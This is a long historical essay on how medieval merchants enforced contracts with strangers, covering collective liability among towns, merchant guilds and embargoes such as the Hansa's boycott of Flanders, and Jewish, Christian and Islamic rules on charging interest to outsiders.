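Court cases are clearer evidence of the practice. In 1238 Beatrice told the Florentine court that the heirs of Ubaldo Viscount owed her money. Pisa refused to pay, and the court granted her the right to retaliate against the whole city. Florence had 36 known cases of dispute, seizure or halted trade between 1280 and 1298, involving as many as 25 cities. University students, who had neither lent nor borrowed, asked for immunity from seizure in Bologna as early as 1155 and in Florence in 1171, which suggests that people had been seizing students' goods.

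The protection reached only some outsiders. In Florence, only Florentines could ask the court to impound a foreigner's goods, and English charters allowed a town to do so only on behalf of its own citizens. A lender from a village with no court, or from a town that the debtor's neighbors never visited, could not have the neighbors' goods impounded. Greif also finds no evidence that the system covered overseas agents. A court could tell whether a man had repaid a loan, but could rarely tell whether he had sold pepper for the best price he could get, a problem the Maghribis used their reputations to solve.

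### Retaliation and in-group policing

Honest courts sometimes disagreed about a debt because the debtor had died, the debt was old, or someone had paid on the debtor's behalf and could not prove it. Greif extends his model to such cases and finds that the towns must then stop trading for a while, even though neither side has lied. If Pisa paid every time Florence complained, the Florentines would gain by inventing complaints, and if Florence let every disputed debt go, Pisa would gain by denying all of them. Both towns lose from the interruption, which discourages them from lying.

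The records suggest that retaliation was not mainly about revenge. A treaty of 1214 between Pisa and Florence provided for retaliation if the judges could not settle a case. Florentine officials later announced "suspensions", after which trade resumed whether or not the creditor had received full compensation, which people seeking revenge would probably have insisted on.

Greif cites a related model that the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin (1996) developed to explain why ethnic groups usually live together in peace. In their model, members of a group know how each of their own people has behaved, but see a person from the other group only as one of "them". A man from group A might cheat a woman from group B, for example, and Fearon and Laitin describe two ways the groups might keep such incidents rare.

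In a spiral, members of group B cannot tell which member of group A is guilty, so they retaliate against all of group A, whose members respond in kind. Fear of this outcome keeps people honest. Under in-group policing, members of group B ignore the offense because they expect group A to find and punish the culprit. Both patterns can sustain themselves, and Fearon and Laitin found examples of each.

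Retaliatory spirals and in-group policing differ most when somebody makes a mistake. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 traders who earn 5 a season from the other group, and one trader from A delivers short weight by accident. If a spiral shuts down trade for four seasons, the two groups lose 4,000 between them. If group A fines the man 20 instead, only he loses money. In-group policing is much cheaper, but it requires group B to trust a punishment they usually cannot see, and group A to want to punish a man who has done them no harm.

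Collective liability gives a town a reason to police its own defaulters. Pisa does so because Florence will otherwise retaliate against all Pisans, and if the Pisans believe this threat, Florence seldom has to carry it out. The Maghribis had no such reason to police their own members, since no Italian could impound a Maghribi's goods in Fustat.

When nobody contained retaliation, it could grow into armed feuds, as it did among German merchants. Until at least the sixteenth century, a creditor might hire a feudal lord with a private army to force a town to compensate him. Frankfurt was involved in at least 229 such feuds between 1380 and 1433, and Nuremberg in at least 200 between 1404 and 1438.

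### Innocent merchants and the end of the system

The system protected a creditor owed money abroad by threatening other merchants from the debtor's town, who were themselves outsiders where they traded. A Pisan wool merchant in Florence could have his goods seized over the debt of a man he had never met. If Pisa paid promptly, he got them back, late and perhaps damaged. If the two courts disagreed, he had to seek compensation from his own town.

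Boerner and Ritschl argue in *The Economic History of Sovereignty* that collective liability also invited recklessness. Suppose a merchant borrows 100 abroad, owes 110, and stakes the loan on a voyage that brings back 250 four times in ten and otherwise nothing. The voyage returns 100 on average, less than the debt. But the merchant clears 140 when it succeeds and pays nothing when he is bankrupt, so he expects to gain 56, while his neighbors expect to pay 66. The lender collects 110 either way and has no reason to refuse the loan. Greif's model leaves this out because it assumes that a defaulter can always pay his fine. Boerner and Ritschl find that the rise of firms reduced the problem. Partners in a firm answer for people they have chosen and can watch, which is not true of everyone in a city.

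Greif thinks the system's success undermined it, an argument he had already made in *Institutions and Impersonal Exchange* (2002). As towns grew, residents no longer knew all their neighbors, and lying about one's town became easier. In 1275 a court at the fair of St. Ives in England summoned merchants from Leicester to answer for the debt of Thomas Coventry. They swore he had never belonged to their community. Soon afterwards Coventry turned up, admitted he came from Leicester, and sued the men who had brought the case for causing him "no small damage". They answered that the court had no authority over them because they were Londoners.

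In the 1130s, London won a legal double standard for its merchants. Their goods could not be seized for another Londoner's debts, but they could still seize the goods of an outside debtor's neighbors.

Growth also divided the townspeople. Rich merchants could borrow on their own names because they had connections and property abroad, so they gained little from collective liability. They also had the most goods for a foreign court to seize. In 1296 some Florentine merchants who needed to travel through Bologna proposed settling a quarrel, in which they probably had no part, with a toll that would fall almost entirely on their own goods. The city as a whole does not seem to have wanted to pay. In 1279 Florence, Venice, Genoa and most of the cities of Tuscany and Lombardy had agreed to abolish collective liability. The agreement evidently did not end it, since the 36 Florentine cases date from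 1280 to 1298, and Florence granted at least 36 new rights of seizure between 1302 and 1314.

England's king could offer an alternative to collective liability, which the First Statute of Westminster ended for debt in 1275. In a statute of 1283, the Crown acknowledged that merchants who had lent money were now impoverished because they had no speedy way to recover it, and it began to build a system in which each debtor answered for himself. Greif takes this as a sign that lending had depended on collective liability. His inference is reasonable but indirect, because the passage he quotes blames the lack of a quick legal remedy and does not mention collective liability. The practice also continued after it was abolished. Of 159 economic letters of London's mayor from the 1360s, 55 refer to it, and half of those concern contracts.

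Royal courts may have weakened other private sanctions as well. Masten and Prüfer (2013), in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, model traders who can boycott a cheat or sue him. They find that boycotts are less effective once courts exist, because some people who would have refused to deal with a known cheat will now take the risk.

### Private judges or public courts

Milgrom, North and Weingast explained trade between strangers at the Champagne fairs by the work of a private judge who keeps records, with no part for towns. Before each deal, a merchant pays the judge a small fee and asks whether his partner has an unpaid judgment against him. If the partner then cheats, the merchant complains and the judge awards damages. The cheat pays even if the judge has no power to arrest him, because otherwise the judge will warn every later partner, and those partners may cheat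 him without any mark on their own records. A merchant pays the fee even when he expects an honest partner, because the judge records only the deals of those who pay, and a partner who knows there is no record will cheat.

Greif objects that this judge could not have known whom he was recording. A cheat could send someone else to trade for him or return under another name. A peasant who lived near the fair could come once, take out a loan and disappear. Milgrom and colleagues also say that the fair's authorities could jail cheats, and if so, fear of jail would explain why traders were honest, whether or not they cared about their reputations. Collective liability handles the peasant better, since under a rule like Henry I's the lender could seize goods from the peasant's village.

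The law professor Emily Kadens argues that medieval Europe had no uniform "law merchant." She is disputing a larger story, to which the private judges belong, in which merchants created such a law and enforced it without any state. The phrase first appeared, as far as anyone knows, in late thirteenth-century England, where it meant mainly that certain courts, which local people could also use, had quicker procedures and accepted different evidence. Before about 1150 most traders sold directly to consumers, so they had little need for special rules for dealing with other merchants. Kadens traces the idea of a universal merchants' law largely to seventeenth-century English polemics, above all a popular commercial manual that Gerard Malynes published in 1622, when lawyers were fighting over which courts should hear commercial cases.

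Her criticism weakens the larger story more than the model, which requires a judge with a good memory but not a common code of law. A stronger objection to the model concerns who the judges were. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs. In a column that Naked Capitalism reposted as *Medieval Champagne Fairs Lessons for Development* (2015), Ogilvie adds that even the town and abbey courts there got their powers from the rulers of Champagne.

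Edwards and Ogilvie reject Greif's account of the Champagne fairs, and the dates support them. His clearest evidence is a regulation of 1260 that let the fair's authorities exclude a defaulter, and then his compatriots too if their home courts did not make him pay. The fairs had been flourishing since the previous century, so this rule cannot explain their rise. In Greif's model, the creditor's court also acts on behalf of local lenders, but the fair towns had no long-distance merchants of their own. Greif answers that running a fair was profitable and that the authorities wanted satisfied visitors. He adds that a town with no merchants abroad could judge disputes between foreigners without exposing its own people to retaliation.

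That answer brings him closer to his critics, since it implies that strangers got justice because it served whoever ran the fair. In 1326 the king of France decided that handing the fairs to royal officials had driven trade away, and restored the older arrangement. Greif reads this as proof that the merchants' communities mattered, but it was also a ruler's decision about how to run his fairs. The dispute over Champagne doesn't undermine the evidence from the English charters and the Florentine seizures, because those come from towns that acted for their own merchants.

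## Merchant guilds and the rulers who hosted foreign traders

In or shortly before 1241, a Flemish merchant in Boston, England, accused an English trader of not repaying a loan. English merchants broke down the doors of the house where the Flemings were staying, dragged out the lender and five others, beat them and put them in the stocks. They also robbed the other Flemings, taking silver cups from the table as the men ate.

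Towns could retaliate against each other by seizing the goods of each other's merchants. A lone visiting merchant could do little to the ruler of a port, who might take his goods or save money by not guarding them. Force was seldom a practical response, because stone castles gave defenders the advantage until the fifteenth century.

Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) asked why a ruler would keep a promise to protect foreigners. They argue that merchant guilds, associations of traders from one town or region, could leave a ruler worse off for wronging even one member. Greif (2006) restates this argument in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*. The merchants are outsiders to the ruler, and their own group protects them.

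### The merchant a ruler would not miss

In the model, the value of a town's trade grows with the number of visiting merchants up to a best level, where one more merchant would add nothing. The ruler collects part of that value in tolls and spends a smaller part on protection. He can protect some merchants and neglect others.

Suppose x merchants together trade goods worth 200x − x² a season. Trade is greatest with 100 merchants, who trade goods worth 10,000. The ruler takes 7 percent of this in tolls and spends 6 percent on protection, leaving him a profit of 100 a season. At a discount factor of 0.9, the profit from all later seasons is worth nine times one season's profit. If the ruler neglects one merchant, he saves the cost of protecting that merchant but loses the profit on the merchant's future visits.

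| Merchants in port | Goods traded per merchant | Saved by not protecting one merchant | Future profit lost if he never returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190 | 11.4 | 16.3 |
| 50 | 150 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 6.0 | 0.09 |

With 50 merchants or fewer, the ruler does better to protect each of them, even if only the victim would react. With 100, the other 99 still trade goods worth 9,999, so losing one angry merchant costs the ruler almost nothing.

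The ruler still comes out ahead if a few loyal friends leave with the victim. If four do, he loses 2.25, which is less than the 6 he saved. Nine merchants would have to leave before he regretted it. In the model, each merchant is negligibly small, and Greif and his colleagues prove that at the best level of trade, no fixed number of friends leaving with each victim is enough to deter the ruler.

If all 100 merchants leave, the ruler loses 100 a season, a loss worth 900 today. Neglecting everybody for a season would save him at most 600, so he keeps his promise. A complete boycott works because the average merchant's business is valuable to him, while a single departure loses him only the last merchant's business, which is worth less.

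### Keeping merchants from breaking a boycott

Once a boycott begins, each visiting merchant becomes valuable to the ruler again. The table shows that he can be trusted to protect up to 50 merchants who ignore the boycott, each of whom would trade goods worth 150 instead of 100. He would still earn 75 a season from them, so the boycott would cost him only 25 a season, or 225 in present value. That is less than the 600 he can save by neglecting everyone. A guild that cannot stop its members from trading during a boycott may therefore fail to deter a ruler from neglecting them.

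Members would stay away without pressure from the guild if they expected the ruler to rob anyone who came during a boycott. Greif shows that this expectation can sustain itself but finds it implausible, since a ruler desperate for trade would be unlikely to rob the few merchants who offered it. He thinks guilds needed a way to pressure their own members, and that they had one because they controlled privileges at home, such as exemption from tolls or the sole right to sell retail. Under Flemish regulations of 1240, a merchant who ignored a ban could not sell, lodge, eat or ship his wool with the others. Anyone who dealt with him anyway paid a fine of five shillings.

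Genoa enforced its boycotts through its city government. In 1340 the ruler of Tabriz, in Persia, confiscated the goods of many Genoese, and Genoa forbade trade there. Three years later Tommaso Gentile, a Genoese on his way to China, fell ill in the Pamir mountains and took the shortest way home, which ran through Tabriz. His father had to explain this to the board of overseas trade, which acquitted Tommaso because illness had forced him to take that road and he had carried no merchandise.

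In *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds* (2018), von der Fehr and Harbord doubt that the threat of expulsion did much to make towns join embargoes. The German Hansa, a loose association of mainly north German trading towns, expelled Bremen in 1284 for refusing to join an embargo of Norway. Greif treats this as a milestone in the Hansa's power to discipline its members. But Bremen's merchants traded successfully outside the Hansa for the next 74 years, and von der Fehr and Harbord find no other town expelled for refusing to join an embargo.

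They suggest that guilds' demands for compensation instead kept merchants away during a boycott. If the ruler in the example can end a boycott next season by paying the merchants he wronged, he expects all 100 merchants back, so the future business of someone who visits during the boycott is worth only about 0.09 to him. Protecting that visitor costs far more, so the ruler will cheat him. Merchants who foresee this stay at home, though most of them expect no compensation themselves.

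The Hansa's own embargoes fit this explanation poorly. During the embargo of 1358, Bruges offered trading privileges to the merchants of Cologne and Kampen. Cologne, a member of the Hansa, refused. Kampen, which was not a member, accepted, so it evidently did not expect Bruges to rob its merchants.

### The embargo of Flanders, 1388 to 1392

The Hansa won its embargo of 1358 against Flanders. Grain ran short in Bruges, and by the summer of 1360 the Flemings had accepted almost all the Hansa's demands, according to Museumsfernsehen's *Proclamation of the Trade Boycott of Flanders*. The burden on members was uneven enough that the town of Thorn, on the Vistula, wrote to Soest in Westphalia asking for help with the cost. *Oost-Pruisische kooplieden vroegen subsidie tegen Brugge*, a Dutch note on the letter, says nobody knows how Soest replied.

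The next quarrel went less well for the German merchants in Bruges. By 1375 they were complaining of a tax on dried fish, a ban on Hamburg beer, and attacks on their warehouses, for which the city would not compensate them. According to the podcast History of the Germans, they planned a secret walkout, but word got out, and the authorities jailed them and seized their goods. The Hansa's towns, which had recently taken control of the Bruges office, had not approved the plan and did not support the merchants.

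A revolt and war then emptied Bruges of most foreign traders. Philip the Bold, duke of Burgundy, inherited Flanders in 1384 and wanted the German traders back. They asked for their old privileges, heavy compensation, and a chapel to atone for the arrests, with three masses a year for those who had died in the revolt. Philip had not made the arrests, and he refused to build the chapel.

In 1388 Lübeck and its neighbors won a narrow majority for an embargo on Flanders, and the Hanseatic merchants moved to Dordrecht in Holland. The rules were stricter than in 1358. The merchants could not trade with Flemings at all or enter Flanders, even without goods, and Hanseatic ports were to confiscate Flemish wares, even from neutral ships.

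The Prussian towns had no direct stake in the dispute, and the other towns won their consent by granting exemptions. The Prussians could trade amber with Flanders, import cloth for the robes of the Teutonic Knights, who ruled Prussia, and visit the markets of neighbouring Brabant. Kampen took in grain ships from Danzig and smuggled goods. The Hansa did not expel the Prussians, which von der Fehr and Harbord attribute to Bremen's success outside the league.

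A settlement took four years, twice as long as in 1360. The Germans gave up the chapel and many other demands. They received 11,100 Flemish pounds for the confiscated goods, a formal apology and better protection against piracy. They returned to Bruges at the end of 1392, although the count of Holland had given them terms about as good. Bruges had the Flemish cloth and the Italian merchants, and some Hanseatic traders had been going there throughout the embargo.

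The outcome broadly supports the model, since a boycott with gaps took longer and won less than a tighter one. It also shows that a partial boycott can still greatly benefit its organizers. In later years, the threat of leaving together was evidently sometimes enough. Bruges compensated Germans for much smaller wrongs, paying 107 pounds in 1397 for damage done in a local hostel and 267 in 1430 for damage done by a moneychanger.

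### Security or monopoly

Greif argues that merchant guilds made rulers' promises to foreign traders credible, which benefited the rulers too. This would explain why powerful rulers let foreigners organize, hold their own courts and elect consuls, which is puzzling if guilds were cartels formed to keep out competitors and raise prices, as an older view holds. Greif adds that trade grew after rulers agreed to these terms, whereas a cartel would have shrunk it.

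Greif's clearest figures concern security more than guilds. Genoa's trade with North Africa never exceeded 500 lire a year before 1160, and it more than doubled after an agreement in 1161 that secured Genoese property and cut customs only slightly. Greif says the agreement held because Genoa and the North African ruler were political allies, an explanation that does not require a guild.

Ogilvie has a simpler answer to his question about rulers. In *Institutions and European Trade* (2011), she argues that guilds were monopolies that lasted because they moved wealth to their members and to rulers at everybody else's expense. Their share of the profits gave rulers reason enough to welcome guilds. She finds that guilds everywhere spent effort on catching members who broke cartel rules, and that their embargoes aimed to widen their own members' privileges, including security and lower taxes,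 and never to make commerce safer in general.

The example shows how a guild could provide security and also become a monopoly. A guild of 100 gives each member trade worth 100, and a guild of 50 gives each member 150, so members gain by keeping others out. Von der Fehr and Harbord show that this exclusion has a limit, because if the guild had fewer than 50 members, the ruler could credibly promise to protect outsiders and invite them in. But the ruler would have treated 50 merchants honestly even without a guild, so a guild of that size adds no security, and the other 50 merchants lose their trade.

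Greif accepts that the Hansa, once secure, crushed rival groups of traders regardless of their efficiency. He regards this as a later corruption, while Ogilvie thinks monopoly was the purpose all along. The payments from Bruges are good evidence that members got real protection. Nothing in them suggests that the Hansa protected anyone else, so Ogilvie's account is more convincing on this point.

Foreigners could also get protection without guilds. Gelderblom and Grafe (2010), in *The Rise, and Fall of the Merchant Guilds*, accept that guilds helped merchants with security and contracts. But according to collective-action.info's *Merchant guilds*, which draws on their work, better legal protection later let merchants operate more cheaply on their own, and guilds lost popularity in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Amsterdam barred merchant guilds and became the greatest trading city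 in Europe.

Gelderblom, in *Cities of Commerce*, attributes such improvements to rivalry. Bruges, Antwerp and Amsterdam, which led European trade in turn, kept adapting their laws and courts to merchants' needs because they feared a rival would displace them. This weakens a premise of the guild model, which leaves out competing ports and lets the ruler choose which merchants to protect. If a town's courts treat all visitors alike, the ruler cannot neglect one merchant and keep the other 99. He must protect everyone or no one, and in the example he protects everyone.

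Rivalry had limits, though, because merchants would put up with a good deal to be where other merchants were, as the Hansa's return to Bruges in 1392 shows. The courts of a great trading city were not always fair, either. In 1438 the Bruges aldermen, who served as the city's judges, ruled against the Genoese merchant Luca Spinola in a dispute with a Florentine who had commercial ties to two of the aldermen. Genoa protested repeatedly, and in 1442 Bruges temporarily closed the Genoese merchants' headquarters.

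### Outsiders who could not organize or leave

In 1280 most of the foreign merchants in Bruges moved to nearby Aardenburg to protest their treatment, and they returned two years later under a new agreement. Bruges then respected the rights of the well-organized Italians and Spaniards but continued to ignore those of the Germans, who had suffered the same abuses and joined the same walkout. The Germans' office could bind only the merchants who happened to be in town, and Greif argues that the city had learned which groups could organize another walkout. By 1307 the Germans' home towns were able to act together. The Germans left that year without the other foreign merchants, and afterward Bruges kept its agreements with them for decades.

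Traders could sometimes resist a ruler without a formal guild. Around 1050 the Muslim ruler of Sicily charged Jewish traders a tariff of 10 percent instead of the lawful 5. These traders, known as the Maghribis, sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year he dropped the extra charge. They had two advantages over a lone merchant. The higher tariff hurt all of them at once, so no one had to be persuaded to act for someone else, and they had another port to go to.

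Leaving became harder for merchants when rulers merged their territories. After 1433 the duke of Burgundy ruled both Flanders and Holland, so a merchant who moved from Bruges to Dordrecht was still in the duke's lands. Hanseatic embargoes became much rarer. Peoples tied to their land, such as the Native nations whose treaties the United States later broke, had even less leverage.

Greif draws the hopeful lesson from the guilds that a strong party may gain by helping weaker ones organize against it. He suggests that French kings strengthened bodies that let their lenders act together because this made it easier to borrow. A ruler has this incentive only when the outsiders own something he wants and can refuse to bring it to him. If they cannot refuse, he would lose something by giving them the power to punish him and gain nothing he could not already take.

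## Religious rules on lending and dealing with strangers

In Deuteronomy 23:19-20, Moses tells the Israelites not to charge interest to a "brother" but allows them to charge it to a foreigner. This double standard is written into scripture, whereas historians have to use the Maghribis' letters to work out how they treated outsiders. Jews and Christians have argued about the passage ever since, and Muslim jurists have had a similar argument.

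In *General Economic History*, the German sociologist Max Weber traces the ban on interest partly to military needs. A man who fell into debt might lose his land or his freedom, and his clan would then lose a soldier. Most early loans were for emergencies, and clan members helped each other without payment. Weber therefore concludes that interest began with loans to outsiders or between social classes.

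It is not obvious who counted as a foreigner. Issler (2016) describes three readings of the passage, which is sometimes called the "Deuteronomy double-standard". Some readers think it distinguishes people by ethnicity but that charging interest is always wrong. Others accept both the ethnic distinction and a separate standard for each group. A third group thinks the passage contrasts a poor man with a merchant, which fits the parallel laws in Exodus and Leviticus, where the borrower is poor.

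The rule did not divide people purely by ethnicity. Psephizo's *Do we ignore biblical teaching on usury?* points out that Israelites had to treat a resident alien (*ger*) like a brother. The foreigner in the verse is a *nokri*, who lived outside Israelite society, and the blog Hadley Rectory argues that loans to such a person were commercial.

### Whether interest wrongs the borrower

A lender who names his rate and sticks to it deceives nobody, so charging interest only to outsiders is exclusion and not exploitation.

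Michael Guttmann, a scholar quoted in Green Room Blog's *Interest on Loans in the Old Testament, Part 3* (2019), argues that the permission to charge foreigners interest only made trade equal. A foreigner had no duty to lend to an Israelite for free or to cancel his debts in the release year, which came every seventh year. Suppose an Israelite and a foreign merchant lend each other 100 for a year, and the foreigner charges 20 percent. If the Israelite could not charge interest, he would pay 20 and receive nothing. In a release year, he would also have to write off the 100 he had lent and would still owe 120.

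This is a good argument about merchants who borrow from each other, but it does not justify charging interest to a hungry foreigner who will never have anything to lend. *Of biblical interest, brotherhood and charity* argues that the ban on interest was meant to limit a creditor's power over his debtor. If so, allowing interest on loans to foreigners left them exposed to that power, and a foreigner with only one possible lender could suffer badly from a loan even if nobody cheated him.

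### From Ambrose to Calvin

Ambrose, the fourth-century bishop of Milan, thought the permission to charge foreigners interest was meant to harm enemies. "Where there is the right of war, there also is the right of usury," he wrote (translation from Szendy's *Usury*). The eighteenth-century economist Faiguet de Villeneuve took him to mean that a man could demand interest only from someone he was allowed to kill. On Ambrose's reading, lenders should not charge interest to foreigners with whom they are at peace.

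Around 443 Pope Leo the Great forbade both clergy and laity to lend at interest. According to Gottesdienst, a Lutheran blog, his letter entered the official collection of church law around 774. Gratian's twelfth-century collection of church law also included Ambrose's sentence, and some canon lawyers concluded that a Christian could charge interest to Saracens and other enemies. Thomas Aquinas disagreed in the thirteenth century. He thought God had merely tolerated interest from foreigners so that greedy Israelites would not take it from one another, and that Christians should treat every man as a neighbor and brother.

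The church pursued its ban on lending at interest more determinedly as trade grew, and it made many lenders give back the interest they had collected when they were on their deathbeds. But merchants needed capital. *Tolerance of Usury* (2012) reports a talk by the historian Brian Tierney, who finds that people commonly tolerated lending at interest by the fourteenth century. Weber says that in the fifteenth century the Florentine bankers were too powerful to resist and the church itself had to borrow at interest.

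John Calvin dropped the distinction between brother and foreigner. In a letter of 1545 he wrote that a total ban on interest would bind the conscience more tightly than God had. He argued elsewhere that the ban was meant to keep the poor from destitution and did not protect rich men who did business with borrowed money. A lender therefore had to ask whether the borrower was poor, whatever his nation. Calvin's followers took longer to accept this, and Calvinist synods repeatedly tried to keep lenders and their wives from Communion.

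### Nelson's "universal otherhood"

The American historian Benjamin Nelson drew a general thesis from this history in *The Idea of Usury* (1949), which the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society summarizes in three stages. Ancient Jews and early Christians practiced a "tribal brotherhood" with one rule for members and another for strangers. From the twelfth century the church tried "universal brotherhood", under which nobody should pay interest. Calvin and other reformers then created a "universal otherhood", in which all people became brothers by being equally others to one another.

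In a hypothetical example, a lender in the first stage charges his brother no interest and a stranger 10 percent. In the second stage he must lend to both without interest, and in the third he charges both 5 percent. The stranger then pays less than he did at first, but the brother has lost his interest-free loan. Nelson argues that a single rule for everyone lasted only after people's obligations to their brothers weakened.

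A man may lend to his cousin without interest because he expects help in return, but he has little reason to do the same for a stranger in another city. The medieval ban on usury therefore drove lenders to evade it. First Things' *Usury and Brotherhood* discusses the critic Lewis Hyde, who describes the usury debate as a series of attempts to decide how wide the circle of free giving should be.

The thesis needs qualifying, because Calvin still thought Christians should lend to the poor without interest. The duty once owed to brothers became a duty of charity owed to the poor, whether or not they were kin.

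Nelson's thesis also concerns interest, and there is no reason to expect rules on theft or fraud to change in the same way. A community can function without free loans between members, but it cannot let them rob each other, so a single rule on robbery for everyone would have to give strangers the protection members already have.

### The rabbis on cheating gentiles

Rabbinic law moved gradually in that direction. The main discussion is on two pages of the *Babylonian Talmud*, a record of rabbinic debates completed around the sixth century. It starts with a lawsuit between a Jew and a gentile. In the second century, Rabbi Ishmael said the judge should rule for the Jew under Jewish law if possible, under gentile law if not, and by subterfuge if neither law allowed it. Rabbi Akiva forbade the subterfuge because it would dishonor God's name.

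Later rabbis noticed that Akiva's reason seems to permit the trick whenever God's name is not at risk, although he had also taught that robbing a gentile is forbidden. He derived this prohibition from Leviticus 25, under which a Jew enslaved to a gentile cannot simply be taken from his master. His family must buy him back and calculate the price exactly.

Rabbi Joseph suggested that the ban on robbery protected only resident aliens who kept basic moral laws. Abaye replied that the passage in Leviticus covers idolaters too. Raba then proposed that robbing a gentile is always forbidden, but that escaping a debt to him is not robbery, so a Jew may do it if it brings no disgrace on God's name. Abaye objected that freeing a slave early amounts to canceling a debt, and Raba answered that the master owns the slave's body.

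Deuteronomy requires an Israelite to return what his "brother" has lost, so the rabbis ruled that he need not return what a gentile has lost. This is again exclusion, the refusal of a favor. Samuel also allowed a Jew to profit from a gentile's mistake, which, like escaping a debt, is exploitation. He once agreed to pay a gentile four zuz for a golden bowl that the seller thought was copper, and then held back one of the coins.

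These rulings come from a discussion that began with a question about customs collectors who took whatever they liked. Samuel also held that Jews must obey the law of the state. A note in the English translation cites the historian Heinrich Graetz, who tied the dispute over robbing gentiles to the tax that the emperor Vespasian imposed on Jews and Domitian collected harshly. This history may explain why some rabbis tolerated tricks against officials, but it hardly explains the case of the bowl.

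The Tosefta, an older rabbinic collection, treats robbing a gentile as worse than robbing a Jew. *Robbing non Jew TB Baba Kamma 113* (Greene, 2024), a rabbi's blog post, explains that a Jew robbed by another Jew does not blame the Torah, whereas a gentile victim may. Bahya ben Asher, a Spanish commentator writing around 1300, repeated the argument, saying that Jews should be models of morality and that those who steal bring the Torah into disrepute (Hadran, *Stealing from a Gentile*, 2024). Rabbi Phinehas ben Yair had already applied this reasoning to lost property, which a Jew had to return if keeping it might dishonor God's name.

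This is a spillover argument, since cheating one outsider harms the cheat's whole community by making other outsiders think worse of all Jews. But that harm would not deter a selfish cheat. Suppose he gains 30 and the scandal costs each of the 100 families in his community 1. The community loses 100, but his own family loses only 1. To deter him, the community has to punish him, or he has to regard the disgrace as his own sin, as the rabbis taught.

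Fear of disgrace also protects a gentile only if he might find out what happened. The man who sold the golden bowl would have blamed nobody if he never learned what it was. The outright ban on robbery applies whether or not the victim finds out.

Community discipline could also work against outsiders. Raba, or in another version Rabbi Huna, announced that a Jew who volunteered evidence for a gentile against a Jew in a gentile court deserved to be banned. The reason was that such a court might order payment on the word of one witness, while Jewish law normally required two. But the rule discouraged Jews from helping a gentile with an honest claim.

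Menachem Meiri, who wrote in southern France around 1300, rejected most of this double standard. He held that the unequal rules applied to ancient idolaters who had no law to restrain them. Peoples disciplined by religion, such as the Christians around him, had the same rights as Jews, including in cases of lost property and mistakes. His rule protects gentiles because of how they live, even if they would never discover that a Jew had cheated them. Most of his commentary remained in manuscript for centuries, which limited his influence.

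The *Shulchan Aruch*, the sixteenth-century code of Jewish law that became standard, forbids stealing from Jews and gentiles alike, but it kept some distinctions between them over lost property and mistakes. *The Law of Robbery*, a scholarly chapter, says that the rabbis created a double standard and that its practical effects were later removed.

### Interest outside Muslim territory

Islamic law forbids *riba*, which most jurists take to include all interest on loans. But Abu Hanifa, the eighth-century founder of the Hanafi school of law, allowed a Muslim who entered non-Muslim territory under a promise of safe passage to take interest from a non-Muslim there. His student al-Shaybani agreed.

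Hanafi jurists reasoned that Islamic law did not protect property in enemy territory, so a Muslim visitor could keep whatever its owner willingly gave him. But in return for safe passage he had promised not to betray his hosts, so he could not steal from them or defraud them. The Hanafis also cited a report that Muhammad had said there was no *riba* between a Muslim and an inhabitant of enemy territory.

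Abu Yusuf, Abu Hanifa's other leading student, rejected the exception, as did the Maliki and Shafi'i schools and most Hanbali jurists. They argued that the Quran's ban binds a Muslim wherever he goes, and that the report about Muhammad was too poorly attested to override it.

Abu Hanifa, like Ambrose, based the right to charge interest on a state of war. His view also distinguishes unusually clearly between exclusion and exploitation, because a visitor who may charge a stranger interest must still keep every promise to him.

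### Weber's two ethics

Weber thought that all early commerce had a double ethic. In *General Economic History* he writes that members of a clan or religious brotherhood did not seek unlimited profit from each other, while every foreigner was originally an enemy to whom no ethical limits applied. Modern capitalism joined the two standards. People began to calculate gain in dealings with their own families and neighbors, a change Nelson later emphasized, but they also limited their pursuit of gain from outsiders.

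Weber's best illustration is the Protestant sects in America. A sect admitted people only after examining their conduct and expected its members to be honest with everyone, so outsiders could treat membership as a certificate of honesty. Weber says that until fifteen or twenty years earlier, a newly arrived banker or doctor could expect questions about his religious community, and his prospects depended on the answer. Quakers, Baptists and Methodists liked to say that the godless did not trust one another and came to them to do business.

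The account explains how a group could profit from policing its members' treatment of strangers, but it relies on anecdotes. Weber's starting point, that foreigners have no moral protection, is also too simple. Rabbi Huna, for example, allowed Israelites to take the property of foreign peoples in war but not in peace.

Capitalism did not fully merge the separate ethics for insiders and outsiders either. The stock dealers Adam Smith described kept their bargains with each other but lied to the public, even in one of the most commercial cities in the world. Medieval Italian towns got their merchants to repay foreigners by putting the merchants' neighbors' goods at risk, which did not require anyone to care more about strangers.

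### Weber, Sombart and the Jewish moneylender

Weber claimed that Judaism had kept the double ethic after others gave it up, and he called the tax collecting and government lending that followed from it "pariah capitalism". The German economist Werner Sombart had gone further in *The Jews and Modern Capitalism* (1911) and argued that capitalism itself was Jewish in nature and origin. Weber rejected that claim and pointed out that lenders everywhere had charged interest, including medieval monasteries.

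Both men nevertheless used a rule about interest to describe the character of a people, and this fed antisemitic claims that Jews were free to cheat everybody else. Brody (2020) says in *What Great Transformation?* that Sombart's argument relied on racist stereotypes and shoddy scholarship. Sombart later aligned himself with the Nazis. Brody also says that the affair discouraged other scholars from studying the subject, and that most historians of Jewish economic life now prefer detailed studies of particular places to theories about Jews in general.

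A rule that allows interest from outsiders does not show how many people lived by charging it. In the abstract of *Religion and Economy in Pre-Modern Europe*, Julie Mell argues that most medieval Jews were not professional moneylenders, even in thirteenth-century England, supposedly the strongest case for the view that they were. In her later book, *The Myth of the Medieval Jewish Moneylender*, she accepts that a small Jewish elite lent professionally. In the Liminalities interview *Myth of the Jewish Money Lender with Julie Mell*, she adds that the main medieval campaign against usury targeted Christians.

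Some historians doubt that her English evidence applies to the rest of Europe. According to Mosaic's *Setting the Record Straight about Jews and Usury in the Middle Ages* (2020), Pinchas Roth criticizes her for neglecting rabbinic writings, though these are also most informative about the elite. These objections concern how common Jewish moneylending was, and they do not support Sombart's theory.

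Jewish lenders were themselves outsiders, and rulers often betrayed them. Weber describes a "sponge policy" in which a ruler let Jews lend to his subjects, then confiscated their profits and outstanding loans and expelled them. A lender who faces a one-in-five chance each year of losing a loan this way has to charge 25 percent interest just to break even, because for every 100 he lends, he collects 125 only four times out of five. Some of the interest that Christians paid therefore covered the risk that their own rulers would cheat the lender.

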